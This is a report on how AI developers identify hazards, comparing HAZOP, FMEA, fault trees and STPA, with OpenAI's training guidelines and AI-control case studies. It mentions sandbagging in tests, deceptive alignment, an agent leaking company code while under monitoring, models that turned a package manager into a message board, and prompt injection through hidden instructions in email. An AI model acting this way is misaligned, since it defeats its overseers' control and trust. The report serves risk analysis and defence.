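The broadest outside assessment is *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), by an Oxford-led group with members from more than a dozen organisations. It compares current practice with established risk standards and finds that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help with weapons, and on what it tends to do, such as deliberately underperform in tests. These frameworks pay less systematic attention to affordances, the means a particular setting gives the model, and to the context in which people use it.

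A hazard list that starts with dangerous capabilities gives a team no reason to think about customers. It would miss the hazard of a model writing slightly insecure code for a login page, because writing such code would not normally count as a dangerous capability.

Anthropic's pilot is a partial exception because Anthropic chose pathways by asking where the model would have the most power. But it asked this about only a few powerful institutions. The hospitals, banks and accounting firms that use the same model would need their own analysis, and Ziosi and colleagues note that developers have no standard way to list the dependencies between a model and the products built on it. The developer and the company building the product may each assume that the problem lies with the other.

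They also report that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. This claim comes from a discussion of uneven documentation and has no count behind it, so it is better read as an expert judgement than as a survey result. They describe their whole list of problems as illustrative and warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers understand poorly. Developers could usefully add the same warning to their lists of hazards.

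One remedy is to start from an existing taxonomy, a catalogue of published risks compiled by other researchers, which should help with unknown knowns. Ziosi and colleagues repeat a caution from earlier work that taxonomies based on little data can give a misleading impression of completeness. Checking every entry in a taxonomy, even one with a thousand risks, shows only that the team has considered the risks listed there. Ziosi and colleagues also recommend that the team's own risk register record the scope, the assumptions and the methods used to identify each risk, with a history of changes.

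Among its open problems, the review classifies the neglect of affordances and deployment context as a shortcoming in implementation, which companies could improve on using existing knowledge. Unknown risks and complex interactions are classified as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, because existing techniques capture them poorly. Adopting every standard technique should therefore help more with the first problem than the second.

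The review that gave one developer 0% for justifying its exclusions had similar results. It made 780 such judgements, 65 for each of twelve developers. Scores were generally low, and a systematic search for unknown risks was among the practices most often missing. The review graded published policies, so a company with good methods and a vague document would score badly. Some of its contributors also worked on the Oxford-led review, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

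### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories have to assess four named risks, the same four that OpenAI lists in its 2026 framework. OpenAI probably included manipulation because lawmakers and the experts who drafted the Code had put it on their list.

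The Code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it specifies. A signatory lists other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. It then studies the nature and sources of those risks and decides which are systemic, a term the Act reserves for large-scale risks from the most capable models. It must develop scenarios for each systemic risk. The sources of risk it considers should include the model's affordances and context as well as its capabilities, so the Code covers much of what Ziosi and colleagues find missing.

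A conscientious signatory could count the login-page flaw as a systemic risk. The Act's definition refers to effects that can spread at scale along the chain from developer to final user, and a flaw copied into ten thousand products fits it well. But the Code doesn't prescribe how to search for risks. A team could satisfy the wording with a short meeting or a year of careful analysis, and an inspector would have to judge whether the result was good enough.

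California took a narrower approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

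So SB 53 doesn't require a general search for hazards outside these kinds of conduct, and an unforeseeable hazard isn't a catastrophic risk under its definition. The login page case doesn't meet the conduct requirement, because the agent wrote ordinary code under supervision and a human committed the crime. It might not meet the damage requirement either. Suppose each of the ten thousand firms loses $200,000, for a total of $2 billion. If a hundred gangs each rob a hundred firms, each gang causes $20 million in damage, which is far below the threshold unless a court treats their crimes as one incident.

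Lawmakers have good reasons to define duties narrowly, since a company needs to know what it must do. Developers can also do more than the law requires. But if a developer uses the legal list of hazards as its own working list, its safety team could comply fully with SB 53 without doing anything to support claim 4.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

During 2026 OpenAI found that its existing lists were not enough. In July it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". In August, in a statement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach extending beyond the Preparedness Framework.

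*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, sets out part of that approach. It covers reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI now believes that continuing any such training run for a frontier model should require structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

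The change of timing is useful in itself, because a model in training can already write code, use tools and attack the systems around it. Most safety arguments for AI have concerned the release of a finished model, and a hazard list drawn up just before release comes too late to help prevent harm during training.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the safety case should cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. In alignment training, people and automated tools check the data and the reward system for flaws that could teach the model to cheat. Containment isolates the model from other systems, and red-teamers continually look for ways out. Monitoring should catch misbehaviour during a run, and if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

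These three headings are layers of protection, so they organise the argument by what stops harm rather than by what causes it. This helps with completeness, because a sound barrier also blocks attacks that nobody listed. Monitoring gives less of this protection, since OpenAI asks for a system that reliably catches *known* types of misaligned behaviour. For unknown types, the guidelines include tamper-proof records of everything the model did in training, testing and internal use, which investigators can search after something has gone wrong.

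Once the safety case is complete, a different team member writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the case and independently assessing the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

Suppose a training team argues that its model can't reach the internet because engineers have closed every outside connection. A dissenter might notice that the model can still install software from an internal server that is itself connected to the internet. The team would then have to close that route, explain why it is harmless, or persuade every reviewing leader to accept it. In an ordinary workshop, someone could raise the same point and the group could move on without resolving it.

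Whether a dissent report can support a completeness claim depends partly on how often dissenters find missing hazards and on what OpenAI asks them to look for. Someone who checks each step of the written argument may never ask which harms it leaves out. Dissenters work for the same company as the people they are criticising and have probably read the same papers, so they may miss the same hazards. OpenAI also gives internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and wants auditors to see enough to verify it.

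The guidelines also cover gaps in the safety case that everyone missed. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI follows its plan for pausing all affected training runs. After a serious incident, researchers investigate what caused the behaviour, for example by removing parts of the training and checking whether the behaviour still appears, and the company publishes the findings. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it announced them, and expected to revise them within weeks.

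## How do HAZOP, failure mode analysis and fault trees look for hazards?

A dissenter who suspects that a safety case leaves out a hazard needs to see how the team searched for hazards. Since the 1960s, chemical engineers have had a method that records this search. In 1963, three people at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries spent four months reviewing the design of a new phenol plant. They began by asking what the alternatives were to each part of the design, and later switched to asking how each part might deviate from what its designers intended. The second approach became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP.

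### HAZOP, one node at a time

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the procedure for an industrial plant. About five to eight people take part, including designers and the staff who will run the plant, under an experienced chair who is independent of the operator. They divide an up-to-date drawing of the plant into nodes, typically one pipeline with the vessels at each end, and take each node through the same steps:

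1. The designer states the design intent, which is what the node is for and how it should run. For example, a pipe should carry 40 litres of coolant a minute at 20 °C.
2. The chair combines a parameter, such as flow or temperature, with a guideword, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". "More" and "flow" give the deviation "more flow".
3. The team works out what could cause the deviation and what would follow from it.
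4. If the cause is believable and the consequence serious, the team checks whether existing safeguards are good enough.
5. If they aren't, the secretary records the problem and the name of someone who will deal with it. The team leaves the solution for later and moves on.

After applying the last guideword to a pipeline, the team colours it in on the drawing and starts on the next one. At the end, the team reviews the whole drawing with some extra guidewords. A medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes around 40 meetings.

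The company with the email-and-code agent could treat the agent's request to send an email as a node. The design intent might read: "When the customer asks, the agent promptly sends one email, with the content requested, to the person named." Six guidewords would give a worksheet like this:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The email never goes out | The mail server rejects it and the agent reports success | The customer misses a legal deadline | Delivery receipts |
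| More | The agent sends 5,000 copies | A slow reply from the server makes it keep retrying | The mail provider blocks the customer's account | Hourly sending limit |
| Part of | The email lacks a safety warning | The agent shortens a long draft | The reader follows incomplete instructions | None |
| As well as | The agent attaches a confidential file too | It adds the whole folder for context | A trade secret leaks | Attachment scan |
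| Other than | The email goes to a stranger | Two contacts have the same name | A private message leaks | Approval step for new addresses |
| Late | The email goes out after the customer has cancelled it | The request waits in a queue | The customer is committed to a deal it had dropped | None |

The team would record follow-up actions for the two rows without a safeguard. Its list already included leaks to strangers, under unauthorised actions. The late email is a new hazard, because the customer did authorise it at the time.

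The New South Wales Department of Planning expects the guidewords to explore "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate from the design intention". At most, they can make the team ask every question, and the answers still depend on what its members think of. If the agent has 12 nodes with four parameters each, seven guidewords produce 336 prompts, and the worksheets can show that the team discussed every one. Another team might have realised that an email can also go to a stranger because an attacker hid an instruction in an incoming message. Both teams' worksheets would be full, so a reviewer who only looked for empty boxes would miss the difference. The team also considers deviations one at a time, and covering every pair would take 56,280 discussions.

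A HAZOP team takes the drawing and the design intent as given. At the node where the agent edits code, the intent might be "code that works and is secure". The guide word "part of" would then lead the team to consider a login page that works but isn't secure, so a HAZOP would probably find the flaw. But, as with the twelve-box table, the team would record the consequence as a break-in at one firm unless the drawing included the other 9,999 customers.

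### When nobody can state the intent

Sending an email is a narrow enough task to have a clear design intent. The intent of the model behind the agent is harder to specify, but it might be "help with whatever the customer asks, without causing harm". "Less help" then covers both refusing to explain a drug dose to a nurse and refusing to explain nerve gas to a terrorist, but only the first is a deviation. To tell them apart, the team must already know which kinds of help are harmful, which is much of what it was trying to find out.

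A related difficulty is that misuse can follow the user's intent exactly, for example when a fraudster asks for a convincing fake invoice and gets one. The team can call this a deviation from the developer's intent, but only if the developer thought to exclude it.

*ARGOS* (2026), a paper about robots, traces the problem to the fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", that existing hazard analyses typically start from. Analysts look up the risks of each function on the list. A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has no such list, because each instruction can create a new function. For example, the hazards of "Carry this upstairs" depend on whether the robot is carrying a laundry basket or a baby.

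*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) calls conventional HAZOP obsolete for systems with machine-learned parts and offers a tailored version called HILLS. Ziosi and colleagues say more cautiously that general-purpose AI can strain methods built for bounded, deterministic systems. The milder view seems right, because much of the equipment around a model is bounded, and engineers can state an intent for each tool, permission check and monitor. For example, the package manager that OpenAI's models turned into a message board was clearly intended to supply software components to a test run. A team applying the guideword "as well as" to that intent would ask what else could pass through the package manager. This is easy to see in hindsight, but a team going through several hundred prompts might have spent only thirty seconds on this one.

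### From parts to effects

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers begin with a list of the system's parts. For each part, they write down the ways it can fail, the causes of each failure and its effects on the whole system. For example, the agent's approval step might let every email through, block every email, or take so long that customers switch it off. The first failure exposes private files, and the third does so less directly.

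An extended version, FMECA, also ranks failures by criticality. Analysts often score severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three. An approval step that silently lets everything through might score 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. One that blocks everything might score 4 × 3 × 1 = 12, with a 1 for difficulty of detection because customers would complain within minutes. The scores only help a team prioritize the failures it has already written down.

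Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, illustrate FMEA with the training stage in which people rate a model's answers. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, in which a model seems to share its developers' aims but doesn't. The cause is that training rewards answers that fool the raters, and the effect is a model that takes harmful actions on its own. They rate its severity as catastrophic, its frequency as low but non-zero and its chance of detection as extremely low. The entry is useful, but AI researchers had been writing about deceptive alignment for years, so in this example FMEA recorded a hazard that was already known.

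An FMEA can cover every part on the list and every failure mode the team thinks of, but it takes the list as given and assumes that harm starts when a part fails. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, challenge that assumption for groups of AI agents, because agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. They describe six ways this can happen, including errors that cascade from one agent to the next, messages that lose information, and agents that talk each other into a false consensus. Agents may also misjudge what the others know, or pursue goals that are reasonable individually but bad collectively.

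The sixth is "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same weakness. This is close to the login-page problem, but Reid and colleagues consider only agents that a single organisation controls, so their analysis does not cover ten thousand separate firms.

One response is to list more parts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers data, models, tools, operating environments, human and organisational processes, attackers and governance. For groups of agents, it adds communication failures and emergent collective behaviour. Emergent collective behaviour is closer to a catch-all category than to a failure mode that an engineer can test, such as a broken tool connection.

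### From a bad event to its causes

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from an undesired "top event" back to its causes. The analyst joins causes with AND if all of them must occur and with OR if one is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

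For the agent, the top event might be "a confidential file reaches a stranger by email". Let A be the agent picking the wrong recipient, B an attacker's hidden instruction that makes the agent forward the file, and C the approval step missing the mistake. Then

top event = (A or B) and C = (A and C) or (B and C).

The two combinations on the right are minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that produce the top event. C appears in both, so the approval step deserves the most attention. If A happens in one email in 1,000, B in one in 10,000, and C in one bad email in 100, the probability of a leak is about

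(0.001 + 0.0001) × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or 11 leaks per million emails.

This calculation treats the failures as independent. But an attacker who can fool the agent may well fool the approval step too, especially if a similar model runs it. If the approval step misses half of the attacker's emails, the total rises to about 60 per million. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that the assumption is rarely justified, because a model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others.

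A missing branch can distort the estimate more than a wrong number. The agent might deal with a large attachment by putting the file in a public folder, where a stranger finds it, and emailing a link. An approval step that checks only the recipients wouldn't catch this. If it happened in one email in 10,000, it would cause 100 leaks per million emails, more than everything else in the tree, but the original calculation would still give 11.

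A fault tree covers every combination of the causes drawn in it, which neither HAZOP nor FMEA normally does. But the top event has to be identified beforehand, and the analyst has to think of the causes.

Event trees start from an initiating event and branch forwards according to whether each safeguard works. Touzet and colleagues start with the release of a model that is good at phishing, then ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether criminals adapt the model and whether existing defences detect the attack. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure. Analysts often use event trees for the sequence of events and fault trees for the chance that each safeguard fails.

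Both kinds of tree work best when engineers can say in advance how a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, think the trees therefore suit conventional machinery better than language models. They also found no objective criteria for how many scenarios are enough. If an analysis covers only some of the scenarios, its total is in effect a lower bound on the risk. This is useful for comparing safeguards, but a safety case needs an upper bound.

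### Lists that other people have made

Checklists and risk taxonomies require less imagination, because somebody else has already written down the hazards. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the best-known collection for AI. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a large catalogue of potential and observed risks, with many overlapping entries. The agent's developers could mark each entry "applies", "doesn't apply" or "not sure", and give a reason. This takes little effort, but because entries overlap, the number a team has ticked off is a poor measure of how many distinct hazards it has covered.

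Even a team that checks the whole catalogue will cover only recorded hazards, and it still has to recognise them in its own product. An entry on insecure code, for instance, wouldn't by itself prompt the team to ask how many customers will receive the same code.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) strongly recommend such lists and distinguish two kinds. Taxonomies sort risks using empirical data, while typologies sort them by concept. Koessler and Schuett think typologies are better for catastrophes caused by AI, since there is no data on these, and taxonomies are better for causes that people have already observed.

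A typology can also expose gaps. A team might sort its hazards by whether a user intends harm and by whether the agent affects one customer or many at once. It would find many hazards in three of the four categories and perhaps none in "no user intends harm, many customers", where the login page belongs. The team would notice this gap only because it chose the number of customers as a dimension, and sorting the same hazards by industry would not have revealed it.

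### What people have tried on AI

Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should feed into safety cases, because safety cases don't themselves aim to cover a comprehensive set of scenarios. For the agent, that would mean using the worksheets and trees as evidence for claim 4. Developers have published very little that could serve as evidence of this kind.

OpenAI published an early example, a short hazard analysis of its code-writing model Codex, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) then set out the method in detail in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. Engineers normally know what a system can do, but nobody quite knew this about Codex, so they tested its abilities before looking for hazards. It could keep track of two or three related variables, for instance, but struggled with four.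 They then went through six sources of hazard: applications, alignment with what users want, system design, legal oversight, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects.

The team rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one row of the sample worksheet, a programmer's code already contains a bug, and Codex continues it with further defects that endanger the security of the programmer's users. The team rated this hazard 2B, which under its rules meant "stop operations and rectify immediately". With controls such as automatic code scanning, the rating fell to 2C, a level that senior managers may accept or reject.

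That is almost the same as the weak login page, and Khlaaf and colleagues separately list insecure code as a security hazard. A team that had read their paper would have had little excuse for leaving out the login page.

Another row covers people who use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. The team rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Frontier models passed that limit long ago, so the rating is out of date, but the row is still useful. To save space, the paper lists only the most pressing hazards, so an outsider can't judge how complete the full list was. But the sample worksheet still gives a reviewer more to question than the description of hazard identification in OpenAI's 2026 framework.

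Koessler and Schuett made the first broad review of techniques that AI companies could borrow. They found more than 100, starting from an international standard and adding methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten. They left out HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and event trees, which they regarded as traditional methods for hardware reliability and possibly too simple for catastrophes that involve complex interactions. They preferred the fishbone diagram, in which a team writes a risk at the head of a fish-skeleton drawing and keeps asking "why?" along each bone. One reason was that it offers more freedom than a fixed set of guidewords.

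That preference is reasonable for most purposes, but the lack of freedom is an advantage when the goal is completeness. Guidewords make a team discuss deviations it would otherwise have skipped, and they leave a record of the discussion. Koessler and Schuett also advised companies to reconsider the hardware methods if one AI system were ever used to keep a dangerous one in check. A model that approves another agent's emails is a modest version of that, and its failure modes would fit easily into an FMEA.

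Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose the most ambitious adaptation in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They think fault trees fall short because nobody can break a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and because an AI system can fail in new ways that no diagram contains. Their alternative starts from four groups of "aspects": the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors study how aspects combine, and how both competence and incompetence in each could cause harm. They trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. A workbook collects the results into a report card.

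For the login page, this should work better than a list of dangerous capabilities, because assessors are supposed to examine combinations such as incompetence at secure coding and access to thousands of firms' software. But the framework has limits as a basis for claim 4. Wisakanto and colleagues describe sampling hazards around each aspect, so an assessor can cover every aspect and still miss hazards. They acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety completely. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so their verdict is not independent.

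HAZOP itself has hardly been used on frontier AI. Koessler and Schuett mention a 2015 adaptation that helps engineers choose test images for computer vision, and HILLS followed in 2022. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists HAZOP and FMEA among strategies for systems built on language models, but only as recommendations. A published HAZOP of a frontier model or an agent built on one, with its nodes and worksheets, is hard to find.

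The other methods have done only slightly better. Koessler and Schuett cite two adaptations of FMEA to AI, from 2020 and 2022, and fault trees from 2017 for a scenario in which a superintelligent AI takes over. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites another version of FMEA, for the process of developing machine-learning systems. Apart from STPA, which examines how people and software control one another, published work consists mostly of proposals and small examples, though companies may have done more in private.

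Researchers have also tried using language models to analyze hazards. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had ChatGPT suggest causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system, and concluded that such models may be useful to human analysts. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) cites a later paper on whether language models could carry out a whole HAZOP without human intervention. A developer could use a model this way on its own products, and it might well suggest causes that a tired team would miss. But if the model under study also did the analysis, the worksheet could omit hazards that the model fails to recognize.

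## How does STPA work, and what has it found in frontier AI?

An FMEA starts with the failure of a part, and a fault tree usually traces an accident back to such failures. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued that this focus on failed parts misses accidents in which every part works as designed. She treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something has to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when that control is inadequate, whether or not any part has failed.

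*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the loss of Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines at landing. Sensors in the legs reported touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. These false signals were normal, but the software's requirements didn't mention them, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running then. The software engineers had started it early to even out the processor's load. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

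In a more everyday case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled cars parked on moving ferries, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks came. The device was working as designed, so an FMEA, which lists the ways a device could fail, would not have identified the problem.

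*An STPA Primer* (2013) explains that a program can be "perfectly reliable", doing the same thing every time exactly as its requirements specify, and still be unsafe because the requirements are wrong. An agent that writes the same weak login page for ten thousand firms is reliable in this sense too.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on Leveson's theory of accidents, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP).

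### The four steps

1. The team lists the losses that the system's stakeholders won't accept, such as deaths or a leaked secret. It draws the system boundary and lists the hazards that could lead to those losses. Turning a hazard round gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system always has to meet.
2. The team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a department, a program or an AI model.
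3. For each command, the team asks when it would lead to a hazard. These cases are the unsafe control actions.
4. For each unsafe control action, the team works out why it might happen. The answers are called loss scenarios.

Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. The engineers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. They also advise against naming a faulty part in a hazard, since this narrows the search too early, and suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about ten.

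Every controller also has a process model, which is its representation of what it controls. In the Mars lander, the software's process model indicated that the spacecraft was on the ground. Many loss scenarios result from a process model that is wrong or out of date.

### A release manager reads the test results

Suppose the company with the email-and-code agent gives it access to only part of a customer's systems at first. A release manager reads the agent's test results and decides when to widen that access.

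The loss is that a customer loses money or records. The team writes down two hazards:

- **H1:** The agent has more access than tests of its current version justify.
- **H2:** The agent can't finish or undo a change it has started.

Turning H1 round gives the constraint that the agent must never have more access than tests of its current version justify.

In the control structure, the head of product sets the release manager's targets. The release manager sends the command "widen access" to an access system, which applies it to the agent. A test team tries the agent on practice tasks and posts the results on a dashboard, which is the manager's main feedback. STPA has four types of unsafe control action, and each gives at least one entry for this command:

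| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The manager doesn't open the backups when the agent needs them to undo a failed change | H2 |
| Given | The manager opens the payment records although the agent often edited the wrong record in tests | H1 |
| Mistimed | The manager opens the payment records before the team has tested the current version | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The manager leaves the payment records open after an update has replaced the tested version | H1 |

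A team that thinks of access only as a danger would probably miss the first row.

Next, the team asks why the manager might open the records too early. One possible reason is outdated feedback. Suppose the test team passes version 7 on Monday, after finding that it edits the wrong record once in 5,000 edits. On Wednesday engineers replace it with version 8, which is faster but makes the same mistake once in 100 edits. Testing version 8 takes until Friday, so on Thursday the dashboard still shows Monday's pass, without a version number. The manager sees the pass and opens the payment records. If the agent makes 2,000 edits a day, version 8 will edit the wrong record about 20 times a day, compared with once every two or three days for version 7.

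The tests were accurate, the dashboard showed the latest result, and the manager followed the rule of widening access only after a pass, so nothing failed. Better tests of version 7 would not have helped. The company could show the version number beside each result and have the access system reject a command to widen access unless that number matches the version in use.

The team then looks for other causes. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) gives a more formal version of step 4 that sorts causes into four classes. The manager might have the right information and still decide badly, perhaps because of a deadline, or might have the wrong information, as above. A correct command might never arrive, or it might arrive but not have the intended effect, for instance if the manager narrows the agent's access while a long job is still running.

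Something similar happened at Google in 2021, according to a 2024 article by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. A program at Google cuts an internal service's quota of computing resources when the service uses much less than its quota. The program received a usage figure that was too low for a critical service, so it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The cut was set to take effect several weeks later so that someone could step in, but nobody was notified, and it caused a significant outage.

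Google's engineers had worked hard on how the program adjusted quotas, but they understood less about the feedback it relied on. They have since seen the same imbalance in many of the systems they analyse.

### What an analysis costs

Google tried STPA in a pilot study of service reliability. According to Simon Mylius's paper *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that accounted for at least four major incidents, which Google believes an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented". That is a good result for less than ten person-months of work, but the estimate is Google's own and concerns incidents that had already happened.

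Falzone and Sloss estimate that later analyses took some weeks of engineers' time each, and report that they found hundreds of scenarios. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a smaller effort, in which two facilitators and a programme owner analysed a programme that curates training materials on generative AI. They met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took roughly 50 hours in all. They described their results as accurate but "not exhaustive".

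People with the skill to do STPA may be harder to find than the time it takes. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, mainly because participants struggled to choose the right level of abstraction. This matters because STPA's third and fourth steps both depend on that diagram.

A frontier AI developer could easily afford to try STPA. Mylius suggests that a company assign one or two people to a single threat model, let them train for a few weeks, and compare what they find with its existing list of risks. Google could teach STPA with its own staff, yet Google DeepMind's safety framework was among those in which Mylius found no systematic method for identifying hazards.

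### Pressure to keep the agent running

Mylius's own analysis concerns a coding agent that an AI company uses internally for research. The agent works with secret code, and nobody knows whether to trust it. The scenario comes from a published sketch of a safety case in which safeguards should prevent harm even if the agent is trying to cause it. (AI researchers call this approach "AI control", a narrower use of the word than Leveson's.)

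The system boundary is the company. Inside it are a total of 13 people, teams, programs and data stores, and the internet is outside. Mylius lists six losses and mentions 18 hazards, then follows one hazard through all four steps. In this example, the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders and the company loses intellectual property.

In one unsafe control action, the safeguards team shuts the agent down too late after an attempted leak. In the matching loss scenario, the team notices the attempt while the agent is doing high-priority research. The people deciding whether to shut it down underestimate the damage a leak would do and overestimate how safe it is to continue under closer monitoring. Security staff object but have no authority to insist, so the agent keeps running and the code leaks.

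No test of the model would reveal this problem, because it comes from how the company makes decisions. The remedy would also be organisational. For example, before any deadline is at stake, the company could give someone the authority to stop the agent.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The scenario above is a good example, but the comparison behind the conclusion is weak because Mylius compared the results with the safety case sketch, which was never meant to be exhaustive. No second team discussed the same system in an ordinary workshop, and such a team might well have thought of commercial pressure. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods could produce similar findings. The paper's four scenarios were chosen for variety, and Mylius does not claim that they are the most important.

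The analysis also takes its hazards from a threat model that it assumes already exists. For the safety case in this report's running example, it would therefore mostly help find missing pathways under claims 1 to 3. It would not add a missing class of hazard unless the team noticed it during the analysis.

### Three methods and a generic AI company

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a similar setting more broadly. They described a generic AI developer based on public documents and laws, and assumed that it already monitors its coding agents, restricts their access and has people review their code. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

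The analysis lists six losses and focuses on two, the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. Its eight hazards include safeguards that don't match the model's abilities, an agent that works faster than its overseers can respond, and a company so dependent on an agent that it can't safely switch the agent off.

The researchers ran three methods in parallel. One, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a companion to STPA for systems that exist only as an outline. The analyst takes a general description of how a system should run and checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each responsibility, and whether the controllers are coordinated. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. Their description had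 15 controllers and 21 control relationships.

This produced about 50 points on which the public record was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents say a lot about monitoring, access restrictions and code review, and much less about who sets the policies behind them. Four tasks had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on the model's access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use
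- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

There were also four mechanisms for enforcing rules, such as limits on the commands an agent can run, but no indication of who writes and revises the rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also found a named officer who can expand a model's deployment before a full audit, but no counterpart who can reduce it. This looks slightly overstated, because another row of their table gives the same officer the power to authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. But nobody is assigned the decision to pull back a model that is already in use. The release manager's company could have the same problem if everyone knew who widens the agent's access and nobody had the job of narrowing it.

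As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, a company may well have an owner for each of these tasks and not have published the name, so the 50 items are best read as questions for developers. OpenAI has since answered part of one by naming, in its September 2026 guidelines, leaders who can veto a training run.

The STPA itself used a much simpler diagram, with a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent as controllers. Seven commands yielded 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second copy of the model grouped them into 35 general types. In one type, staff see they need to stop an agent, but the approval process takes too long. In another, everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the problem. The release manager's mistake is also listed, under "stale or cached feedback". The researchers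 warn that using a language model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

### Safeguards that wear away

Their third method looks for accidents in which no single command is unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) describes a system as a set of linked activities, each of which varies a little from day to day. The analyst asks what happens when several of them vary in an unhelpful direction at once. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, among them writing code with the agent, reviewing it and setting policy, and described four patterns:

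- Staff loosen several safeguards over the same months, because all of them get in the way of the same deadlines.
- A new model replaces the old one overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent writes so much of the company's code that its habits become the standard against which people judge new code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and end up checking that the code matches the explanation.

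The third pattern applies to the weak login page. Once the company's examples and tests contain the same weakness, a reviewer who compares a new page with the existing ones will find nothing unusual.

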